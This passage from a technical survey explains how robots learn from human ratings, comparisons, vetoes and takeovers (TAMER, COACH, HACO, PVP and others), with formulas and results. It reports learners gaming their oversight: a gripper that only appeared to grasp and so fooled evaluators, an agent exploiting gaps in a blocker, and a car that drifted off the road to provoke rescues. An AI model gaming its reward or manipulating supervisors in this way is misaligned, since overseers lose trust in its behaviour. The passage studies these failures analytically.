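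Ensembles can also raise false alarms when more than one action is good. If the demonstrators pass an obstacle on either side, some networks may propose left and others right, and their disagreement can be mistaken for uncertainty. Menda and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expert mostly acts in one way. Diff-DAgger, a 2024 method for diffusion policies, uses the policy's training loss as its measure of uncertainty, as Luijkx and colleagues note in their survey of earlier gates. The loss measures how badly the policy removes noise added to demonstrated actions, and the robot can run the same test on an action it is about to take. If the demonstrations include passing on both sides, either choice should give a low loss, and only an unfamiliar combination of scene and action should give a high one. But the loss still measures familiarity, so it would probably miss the red-light mistake,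 because the demonstrations taught the policy to follow a car that moves off.

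## Learning from human scores, comparisons and vetoes

DAgger and the methods derived from it need a supervisor who can supply the right action in time. Scores and comparisons only require someone to judge what the learner did. Most people who couldn't steer a one-legged robot through a backflip could still tell whether it landed upright. But because scores and comparisons come after the learner has acted, they can't stop a dangerous action during training as a veto can, though they may make the learner safer later.

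### Rating actions as they happen

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the learner and gives positive or negative ratings. Software fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's rating of action a in situation s. The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time to find which actions lead to good outcomes later. TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the human has already considered the consequences of each action. For example, a trainer who sees a car start to drift can give the steering a low score before the car leaves the lane.

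People take time to react, so software also has to work out which action a rating refers to. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to neural networks that learn from images. For each rating h and each recent action, training reduces

ℓ = w [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the probability that the person meant that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. In a game with 20 actions a second, a rating given at the ten-second mark therefore applies to the 76 actions between 6 and 9.8 seconds, each with a weight of about 0.013. The original TAMER compares the rating with a weighted sum of the predictions for all these actions, whereas Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately. Either way, a single rating is a blurred signal, and the model needs many of them to learn which actions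 mattered.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a learner to play the Atari game *Bowling* by judging its play. On average, the learners outscored their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine learners ended up playing better than their trainers. People can thus teach a skill they lack by judging a learner's attempts. Standard reinforcement learning methods had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training.

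The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually two to four seconds after the decisive throw or spin. This delay does no harm in a bowling game, but a car at 20 metres per second covers 76 metres in the 3.8 seconds that one rating spans, far enough to include both a mistake and the recovery from it.

### Praise that depends on past behaviour

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same rating whenever the learner takes it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two runs, some workers saw the dog walk through the squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50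 to 50, workers who had seen the dog cross forbidden squares gave the first step of this route an average rating of 9.8. The other two groups gave it averages of −18.3 and −10.8.

Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a rating as advice relative to the current policy. In reinforcement learning, the quantity that measures this is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of action a is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking a, as in ThriftyDAgger, and V is the average value of the actions the policy would normally choose. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, so it deserves praise, but its advantage falls to about −5 once the learner nearly always takes the best one. The advantage of the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can stop praising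 it.

COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the rating and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇π points in the direction that makes the action more likely, so praise strengthens the action and criticism weakens it. Dividing by the action's probability makes up for the fact that the learner seldom tries unlikely actions. To allow for delay, COACH credits the action taken a fixed time before the rating, and gives earlier actions a share that fades with time.

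One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. Praise could also make it unlearn a behaviour. Suppose, for example, that a burst of quick rewards has led the model to predict a rating of 5 for standing still and 3 for moving forward. A further reward of 1 for standing still pulls that prediction towards 1, and when it falls below 3, the robot moves forward. With COACH, any praise for standing still makes the robot more likely to do so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to raw images from the game Minecraft.

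### Choosing between two clips

People find it hard to keep to the same numerical scale over hundreds of ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead showed people two video clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment, and the rewards in each clip add up to totals R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

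P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the clip the person chose, so it is 0.31 if they pick the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce this loss over all the comparisons so far.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 0.71. This allowance matters most when the totals are far apart, because without it one careless answer could distort the reward greatly.

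Reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase its predicted reward while the person compares clips of the policy's latest behaviour and the reward network trains on those comparisons. The reward network has several copies, and the person sees the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between 35 minutes and an hour of human time. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers worked better than answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The people had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. However, each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and one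 of the researchers judged the clips for two of the tasks.

The method also taught behaviours that had no existing reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In a driving game, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, although changes in the background interfered with this.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the method performed badly. The policy moved on to behaviour that the reward network had no data about, which is another case of covariate shift, here affecting the reward network. In the game *Pong*, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The remedy, as in DAgger, is to keep asking the human about the learner's current behaviour.

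Comparisons use little human time because the learner does most of its practice unwatched. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learning to backflip practised for about 70 hours in simulation, while the human spent less than an hour judging it. A real robot would spend much of that practice time falling.

If one robot run is faster and another is gentler, a person's overall preference between them also doesn't show which quality decided it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own criteria, such as speed, safety or carefulness, and compare runs on each one. The reward model takes the criterion as an input, and the policy learns to do well on all of them. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method scored 38 percentage points higher than methods that used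 a single overall preference or a simple success signal. That figure measures overall improvement, so it doesn't establish how much safer the robots became. People also can't rate a careless run poorly until the robot has carried it out.

### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Its policy learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, so the robot only appeared to be holding it. The human evaluators approved, so training did not push the policy toward a real grasp. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

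More comparisons from the same camera angle would have made this failure worse, because each mistaken approval trains the reward network to score the wrong behaviour highly. An operator controlling the arm would probably have noticed the failure when they lifted the gripper and the object stayed where it was. Similarly, in driving, a lane change that nearly hits a motorcyclist beside the car could look smooth to evaluators who see only the view through the windscreen. Asking them specifically about safety, as Torne and colleagues' method allows, wouldn't help because they couldn't see the motorcyclist.

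### Blocking actions before they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train learners without a single catastrophe. At each step, a human sees the situation and the learner's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its usual reward. A second network, the blocker, learns to make the same decisions from a record of which actions the human blocked and which they allowed. The blocker then takes over from the human permanently.

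The learner finds out that its own choice was bad, but it doesn't copy the substitute action, so it has to discover a better action by trial and error. In *Pong*, the substitute was always to move the paddle up, which kept the paddle out of the forbidden area but taught the learner little about how to play.

Two of the researchers supervised the learners for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down enough for a person to keep up. The blocker then supervised the learners at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

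| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| *Road Runner* | Dying on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

*Road Runner* was harder because there were more ways to die and because dying could raise the score. A learner that died at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The blocker had probably seen too few examples like this to recognise the danger, and reinforcement learning in effect searches for such gaps when they lead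 to reward. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them wasn't enough in any of the games. After mastering *Pong*, the learner still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made it always take its most probable action. They conclude that continued training was erasing what the network had learned about a danger it now rarely met. A robot that keeps learning after release would therefore need its blocker for as long as it learns.

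The researchers also estimated the human time that the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In *Pong*, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. ρ was low because the untrained learner often tried forbidden moves. If it had tried one only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year.

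Real driving is closer to the cases that needed a lot of human time, since dangerous moments are rare and varied. Engineers also can't slow down real traffic to give the supervisor 0.8 seconds per decision, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 16 metres in that time. The experiments covered only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent.

A learned supervisor could also choose the correction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent supervises reinforcement learning on real robots, deciding when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back. The agent learns alongside the policy, so it's likely to be unreliable early in training, when the policy is most dangerous. A human therefore remains ready to take over.

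### Learning from the moments before a takeover

A human takeover shows the robot how to recover, and it also suggests that the human disliked what the robot was doing just before. HG-DAgger discards this second piece of information, but several later methods use it, including HACO and some training systems for production cars. *UniIntervene++* describes another, RLIF, which treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward.

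Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to vision-language-action models with a method usually called Action Preference Optimization. A person watches a cloned policy and takes over when it has difficulty. Software then labels the robot's last ten actions before the takeover undesirable and all other actions, including the human's corrections, desirable.

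Clip comparisons need two attempts to choose between, and for robot actions these should start from the same situation. That is seldom possible, because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't go back and try the other action. Xia and colleagues therefore use a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each action. It begins with how much more likely an action â has become, given the observation o, since the start of the current round of training:

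r = log(π(â | o) / π_ref(â | o))

π_ref is the policy at the start of the round. Training then tries to raise the value

- λ_D σ(r − z₀) for a desirable action
- λ_U σ(z₀ − r) for an undesirable one

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and z₀ measures how far the whole policy has moved from π_ref. Suppose z₀ is 0.1 and both weights λ are 1. Raising the probability of a desirable action from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts its value from 0.48 to 0.58. Lowering an undesirable action from 0.2 to 0.1 lifts its value from 0.52 to 0.69. Because σ flattens out, the benefit of pushing any one action further gradually disappears, which helps the policy keep what it already knows.

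The weights deal with a problem specific to robots. These models represent a movement as a series of tokens, and two different tokens may stand for almost the same movement. The probability of a token is then a poor guide to how far the arm would be from the right place. The software converts the policy's output back into a movement and measures its distance l from the recorded one. Dividing by the total distance in the training batch gives w, and the weights are

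λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U w)

where the two β are constants. Training thus concentrates on good actions that the policy still gets badly wrong, and on bad actions that it still comes close to repeating.

On four simulated tasks, with 50 supervised runs for each, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. Cloning a mixture of the original demonstrations and the new runs gave 39.0%. The same kind of loss without the distance weights gave 43.5%, and most of the full method's gain over that came from one task, making coffee.

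The real task was to pick up a square block with a hole and fit it over a stick. The original policy had learned from 100 demonstrations, and each method then used 20 supervised runs. The researchers tested each policy 20 times in the familiar set-up and 20 times under each of three changes:

| | Familiar set-up | Stick moved | New tablecloth | New stick colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cloned policy | 65% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
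| Cloning with supervised runs added | 65% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 85% | 55% | 30% | 55% |

The difference in the familiar set-up is four trials out of 20 and could be due to chance. The totals over all 80 trials are much stronger evidence, with 45 successes for the method, 25 for the original policy and 22 for cloning. The method also raised success from 70% to 90% on a hanging task and from 85% to 100% on a placing task. But the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time when the tablecloth changed.

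The poor result for cloning contrasts with the gains from corrections in the HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger experiments. Xia and colleagues attribute the poor result to differences between the demonstrations and the supervised runs, which make it hard for a large model to fit both. The way they combined the data may also matter. HG-DAgger trains only on the human's actions, but if their mixture kept the robot's actions from just before each takeover, the cloned policy was being trained to repeat the robot's mistakes.

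As with HG-DAgger, safety during training depends on the supervisor reacting in time. The success rates don't measure how often the robot hit or dropped something before the person stepped in. The fixed window of ten actions is also a rough guess at human reaction time. At 20 actions a second, the rate of the real robot's demonstrations, the window would cover half a second, while MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If the supervisor takes longer than the window to react, the action that caused the trouble falls outside it, and the software labels that action desirable.

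## HACO: learning to drive with fewer takeovers

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) trains a driving policy under a human's supervision, without initial demonstrations or a reward for driving well. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) treats each takeover as a comparison in which the human preferred their own action to the learner's. It also penalizes takeovers, so that the learner comes to need fewer.

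The supervisor sits at a steering wheel in front of a simulator. When the car nears danger, they press a paddle beside the wheel and drive until the car is safe. The computer records every step, including what the learner would have done while the human was driving. HACO learns from these proposed actions and from all the driving that the human allowed, both of which HG-DAgger discards.

### Values without a reward

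HACO has a value function Q(s, a), as ThriftyDAgger does, but no success signal to train it on. Li and colleagues call its output a proxy value. Training reduces

[y − Q(s, â)]² + I · [Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, a_h)]

where aₙ is the learner's action, a_h is the human's and â is whichever one the car carried out. I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second part raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the learner's. If the learner accelerates towards a traffic cone and the human brakes, braking gains value in that situation and accelerating loses it.

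The first part spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened. Its target is

y = γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action the policy might take there, and the discount γ is 0.99. An action that leads to a highly valued situation therefore gains value itself. The part with the logarithm is an entropy term, which is larger on average when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. It encourages the learner to try different things within the range the human tolerates. Without it, the learner might seldom reach the situations the human prefers, and their values would have little chance to spread.

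The cost of a takeover depends on how far the two actions differ in direction:

C = 1 − (aₙ · a_h) / (‖aₙ‖ ‖a_h‖)

Suppose the learner steers right at 0.3 and accelerates at 0.4, on scales from −1 to 1, while the human steers left at 0.4 and brakes at 0.3. As pairs of numbers, the actions are (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.3). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding gives −0.24. Each has length 0.5, so the cost is 1 − (−0.24)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. If the human had steered right at 0.4 and accelerated at 0.3, the cost would have been 0.04.

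The formula doesn't account for how strong the actions are. If the human brakes at 1.0 and the learner brakes at 0.1, with neither steering, the learner receives no penalty, although it can still learn to brake harder from the proxy value.

HACO charges this cost only at the first step of a takeover, because that is when the human objected. A second value function, Q_int, adds up the expected future costs with the same discount. The policy then learns to maximise

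Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − Q_int(s, a)

so it favours actions like the human's, keeps some variety and avoids actions that lead to costly takeovers.

### How many failures the supervisor lets through

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on failures during training. It depends on three properties of the human:

- ε limits the chance that the human's own action is unsafe.
- κ limits how many unsafe actions the human would fail to stop.
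- K is the human's tolerance, measured as the largest area of steering and acceleration commands that they would accept in any situation.

The steps of the proof lead to

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where V is the expected number of failures, with later ones counting for less. At γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 decisions. The first ε covers failures the human would cause by driving alone, and κ adds unsafe actions that they let through. The last term allows for mistakes the human may make later, after accepting an action that led somewhere difficult.

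The theorem as printed has ε² in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives only ε. With ε = 0.001, κ = 0.002 and K = 1 (a quarter of all possible commands), the printed version limits V to 0.31, while the version that follows from the proof limits it to 10.2, which is too weak to be reassuring. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which is false once a policy settles on a narrow range of actions.

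A later paper from some of the same researchers has a simpler bound. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, count actions that go against the human's intentions, and limit them to

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ψ is the share of steps that the human drives, and κ is the chance per step that the learner does something undesirable and the human doesn't intervene. An undesirable action happens either because the human fails to stop the learner or because the human makes a mistake while driving, so the two chances add up. With the same ε and κ, and the human driving 28% of the time, the limit is 0.23.

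Under both bounds, training is about as safe as the supervisor is alert and skilful. A supervisor who intervenes half a second too late has a high κ, however well they drive. Neither bound covers the finished policy, which has no supervisor to stop it.

### Fifty minutes in MetaDrive

Li and colleagues tested HACO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road layouts at random. The car had to reach a destination past moving traffic, cones and warning triangles. Its inputs included its own speed and heading, directions to the destination and 240 distance measurements, but no camera images. They trained the learner on 50 scenes and tested it without a supervisor on 50 others.

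The comparison included Intervention Weighted Regression, a method related to HG-DAgger that gives human corrections extra weight in training. The best reinforcement learning method was SAC, a standard algorithm, trained here with a reward for progress and a penalty for each collision.

| | Violations during training | Steps of training data | Violations per test run | Test runs that reached the destination |
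|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 0.16 | 98% |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 36,000 | 1.00 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 50,000 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 77 | 50,000 | 3.39 | 64% |
| SAC | about 2,770 | 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 82% |
| HACO | 30 | 30,000 | 0.79 | 83% |

A violation is a collision with another vehicle or an obstacle. HACO's training took about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps.

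HACO had about 90 times fewer training violations than SAC, mostly because it learned quickly and so trained for far fewer steps. Supervision also made each step somewhat safer, with 1.0 violations per 1,000 steps for HACO and 2.8 for SAC. The gap was probably wider at the start, because SAC's average includes later training, when it could already drive.

HACO's advantage over cloning is harder to interpret as a gain in safety. Its finished policy had 0.79 violations per test run, compared with 1.00 for the cloned policy, but the cloned policy seldom got far enough to meet much traffic. HACO had about five times as many violations as the human driver. At least one method averaged more than one violation per run, so a collision evidently didn't end the run, and a policy could crash and still reach the destination.

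The researchers trained HACO three times, but ran each of the other human-supervised methods only once, with one person per experiment. In CARLA, another simulator, HACO reached the destination in 35% of tests in an unfamiliar town, the same rate as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. HACO needed 8,000 training steps to reach that rate, while PPO needed 500,000. HACO also had 12 violations in testing, compared with 81 for PPO.

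HACO's policy also drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the supervisor, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down. The policy had copied how people drive when something has gone wrong, which is a risk for any method that learns mainly from takeovers.

The style of takeover also affected success, which fell to 40% when the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time, though this was again a single run.

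### Driving off the road to get rescued

When the researchers removed the takeover cost, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road. This forced the human to take over during training. Nobody took over during the test, and the car never reached its destination.

This behaviour follows from how proxy values spread. Takeovers raise the value of the human's actions, and the first part of the training formula passes value back to earlier steps, including the drift that made the takeover necessary. The formula lowers the value of the learner's proposals during the takeover, but it does not penalise the earlier drift. Li and colleagues explain that Q describes how well the human and learner do together, so maximising it can mean getting the human to drive.

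Suppose the proxy value is 3 when the human is driving and 2 during uneventful driving in the lane. If we ignore the entropy term, a drift that leads to a rescue ten steps later is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 3, or about 2.7, so the policy drifts. Full HACO also subtracts the cost of the takeover. If that cost is 1.96, as in the steering example, discounting it over ten steps gives about 1.8. The drift is then worth only about 0.9, so staying in the lane is better.

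How the takeover penalty is calculated also matters. When the researchers used a constant penalty of 1 for each takeover, the car stayed at its starting point throughout the test. People react late, so the learner may already be steering away from the cone when the human grabs the wheel. The cosine formula then gives a penalty near zero, because the two actions agree. A constant penalty is as large for the learner's correct action as for a dangerous one, and Li and colleagues say this mismatch kept the learner from learning to drive.

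The lack of a reward probably made things worse. If takeovers follow good and bad driving alike, the learner can reduce its penalties by driving less, and HACO's objective has no reward for progress to offset this.

The policy that left the car parked had only 0.42 violations per test run, the fewest of any learned policy in the experiment. Ranking the learned policies by violations alone would have put it first.

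### Fixed values instead of a takeover cost

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng and colleagues first presented in 2023, has no separate takeover cost. HACO widens the gap between the values of the human's and the learner's actions without setting a target for either. PVP sets both targets, by reducing

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, aₙ) + 1]²

during takeovers. The human's action should be worth 1 and the learner's −1. As in HACO, a further term spreads these values to the rest of the learner's driving.

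Peng and colleagues had also considered giving a reward of 1 for human actions and −1 for the learner's rejected ones. They couldn't use the negative reward because the car never carried out the rejected action, so nobody knew what would have followed. In preliminary runs with the positive reward alone, the learner again misbehaved so that the human would always take control. If the human always drives, rewards of 1 at every step add up to 100 with γ = 0.99. PVP's fixed targets keep values at about 1 or below, which greatly reduces what the learner can gain by provoking a takeover, though it may not remove the incentive.

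Two other changes made the learner easier to supervise and teach. PVP's policy always takes the same action in the same situation, because people found random variation tiring to watch and hard to correct. In CARLA, putting the randomness back cut success from 73% to 20% and nearly doubled the number of steps the human had to drive. PVP also draws half of each training batch from takeovers, because the learner could otherwise forget rare lessons, such as how to pull away at the start of a run.

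In MetaDrive, with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, PVP reached the destination in 86% of tests after 40,000 steps, of which the human drove 37%. The success rate was 47% for Intervention Weighted Regression, 14% for HACO, 7% for cloning and 5% for HG-DAgger. HACO had originally scored 83%, a result that now looks fragile. The change of controls and different supervisors could each help explain the drop, as could chance, since Peng and colleagues ran HACO only once.

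PVP's finished policy crashed 0.90 times per run, compared with 2.17 for the cloned policy. During training, PVP had about 77 crashes, more than HG-DAgger's 56 but fewer than HACO's 130. People giving ordinary demonstrations by keyboard crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per 1,000. PVP's rate was 1.9 per 1,000, so letting an unfinished policy drive under supervision raised the crash rate by about half. That increase is a small drawback in a simulator, and keeping it small depends on a supervisor who, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, must stay attentive throughout training.

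Five students also rated how stressful each method was to supervise on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less stress. PVP averaged 4.7, Intervention Weighted Regression 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3.

### Two robots that learn in a quarter of an hour

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) moved the method from simulation to physical robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their version, PVP4Real, adds a behaviour-cloning loss that keeps the policy close to the human's corrections. They trained a four-legged Unitree robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics, both starting with untrained networks.

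The delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images. It made five decisions a second. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including the computing. The researchers compared it with a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of human driving, in 20 trials of each test:

| | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
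|---|---|---|
| Driving straight down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Passing fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Passing a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears, then moving on | 60% | 100% |

The cloned robot often got stuck facing a wall or stopped for no reason. The table counts both as failures, along with collisions, so it doesn't show how many failures were dangerous. PVP4Real still failed two of its 20 trials with a walking person.

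Both robots also learned to follow a person at about four metres, using the person's position and size in the camera image. When the person turned sharply away, which never happened in training, the four-legged robot kept following in all 20 trials, while the cloned policy lost them every time. The researchers suggest this is because demonstrations rarely show the person leaving the image, whereas a policy still in training often loses them, and the supervisor then has to show how to find them again.

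This is stronger evidence than a simulator can give that corrections make deployment safer. It is weaker evidence about safety during training, because Peng and colleagues don't report how often the robots hit something in that phase. People walked across the corridor during training, sometimes directly into the path of a robot that had been learning for only a few minutes, so the person at the joystick was protecting them as well as teaching the robot.

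### Learning when to call the supervisor

HACO and PVP need someone to watch every step. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead let the learner signal when it needs help. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns to predict takeovers with a value function that reverses the signs of PVP's. Training moves the value of the human's action towards −1. It moves the value of the learner's current action towards +1 if that action still differs from the human's by more than a set amount. A high value therefore means a supervisor would probably step in.

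The expert watches the first two runs to provide examples. After that, AIM uses past values to set its threshold for asking for help, as ThriftyDAgger does, with a budget of 5%. The learner takes back control once its proposals are about as close to the expert's as usual.

AIM's values fall as soon as the learner's actions match the expert's, while ThriftyDAgger's novelty score may stay high in places the learner already handles well. On a simple road with cones and a roadblock, AIM triggered requests for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 steps of training, and none after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger still triggered requests near the obstacles after 4,000 steps. But AIM's threshold is relative, so it falls along with the values. Requests become rarer only when new situations score lower than most of those the learner has already encountered.

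Cai and colleagues gave every method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in MetaDrive. AIM reached the destination in 82% of tests, close to the expert's 84%. The success rate was 62% for PVP, 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 33% for behavior cloning.

For PVP and HG-DAgger, attention includes the time the expert spends watching, so their training ended after 2,000 steps. AIM trained for 7,700 steps, and its expert supplied about 1,900 actions, compared with 400 for PVP. AIM therefore got more practice and more corrections for the same amount of attention. That is an advantage if watching is as tiring as driving, but the comparison doesn't show that AIM learns more from each correction.

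It also means the learner drove for about 5,800 steps, most of them with nobody watching. Cai and colleagues report how often the learner disagreed with the expert at critical moments, but not how often it crashed. They didn't test AIM with people, and the expert was a neural network that could take over instantly.

The neural expert may also explain why cloning did much better here than in the HACO experiment, where it reached 1% from 36,000 steps of human driving. A network trained to drive probably behaves more consistently than a person, which makes it easier to copy. An interactive method's lead over cloning therefore depends partly on where the demonstrations come from.

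### Showing the supervisor where the car is heading

A person supervising HACO or PVP has to guess what the learner will do next. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the supervisor a forecast of the car's path on the screen. The forecast covers the next ten steps, or one second, and assumes that the learner repeats its current action. If the predicted path ends in a collision, the human can take over before the car gets there.

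Intervening early creates a new problem for the learner. The human corrects the car while it's still safe, so the recordings contain few of the dangerous situations further along the path. Cai and colleagues fill the gap by applying the correction to the forecast as well. If the learner was going straight towards a cone and the human steered left, software adds the first few predicted positions to the training data, each with the label that steering left is better than going straight. Training then reduces

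−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(aₙ | s̃))

at each predicted situation s̃, where σ is the same function as in Action Preference Optimization and β is 0.1. This raises the probability of the human's action relative to the learner's. An ordinary cloning loss on the real corrections completes the objective.

If L, the number of predicted steps to label, is too small, the data still lack the dangerous situations, but if it's too large, the labels become wrong. For example, steering left may be correct now but wrong half a second later, when the car is already beside the cone. The researchers prove that both kinds of error add to the gap between the learner and the human. In their driving experiments, L = 4 (0.4 seconds) worked best.

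With real people supervising in MetaDrive, the method reached the destination in 76% of tests after 10,000 steps and 12 minutes of training. The human drove for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. The same simulator has now produced three sets of results with human supervisors, and they differ widely:

| Test runs that reached the destination | HACO experiment (30,000–50,000 steps) | PVP experiment (30,000–51,000 steps) | Predictive Preference Learning experiment (10,000–20,000 steps) |
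|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1% | 7% | 0% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 64% | 47% | 23% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% | 11% |
| PVP | – | 86% | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | – | – | 76% |

Shorter training explains some of the lower scores in the last column. Even so, the newest method came first each time in experiments run by its own developers, and the older methods did worse when reused as baselines. The best interactive method consistently beat cloning by a wide margin, but the ranking among the interactive methods is much less certain.

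The forecast could be fairly crude. When Cai and colleagues replaced the simulator's prediction with a simple formula for the car's own motion that treats all other traffic as stationary, the success rate with a neural expert fell only from 81% to 78%. They tested the method only in simulation, and the result may not hold on a real road, where a forecast that treats a crossing cyclist as stationary could show the supervisor a clear path just before a collision.

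## HIL-SERL: reinforcement learning with human corrections on real robot arms

Behavior cloning doesn't reward a policy for doing a task better than its teacher. This matters for robot arms because people are often clumsy at controlling them. An operator steering an arm with a 3D mouse can't feel a part touch its slot, so they move slowly and may need several tries, and the policy learns to do the same. HACO and PVP use value functions, but they also treat the human's action as better than the policy's.

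Reinforcement learning can go beyond imitating the human if it rewards the robot for finishing the task, regardless of how the human would have done it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms this way. Human demonstrations and corrections help the robot reach its first successes, and the reward then determines which actions it learns to repeat.

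### A success detector and two buffers

The reward comes from a success detector, a neural network that looks at camera images and outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A value function Q learns from these rewards, with the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the detector's output, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The policy then learns to maximise Q plus the same entropy term as in HACO, but without HACO's takeover cost.

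The discount γ makes a success worth more the sooner it comes. In the task of inserting a memory card into a computer's motherboard, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times a second. HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds on average, and a success that far away is worth 0.97⁴⁸, or about 0.23, at the start of an attempt. An imitation method took 8.3 seconds on average, which reduces the value to about 0.08.

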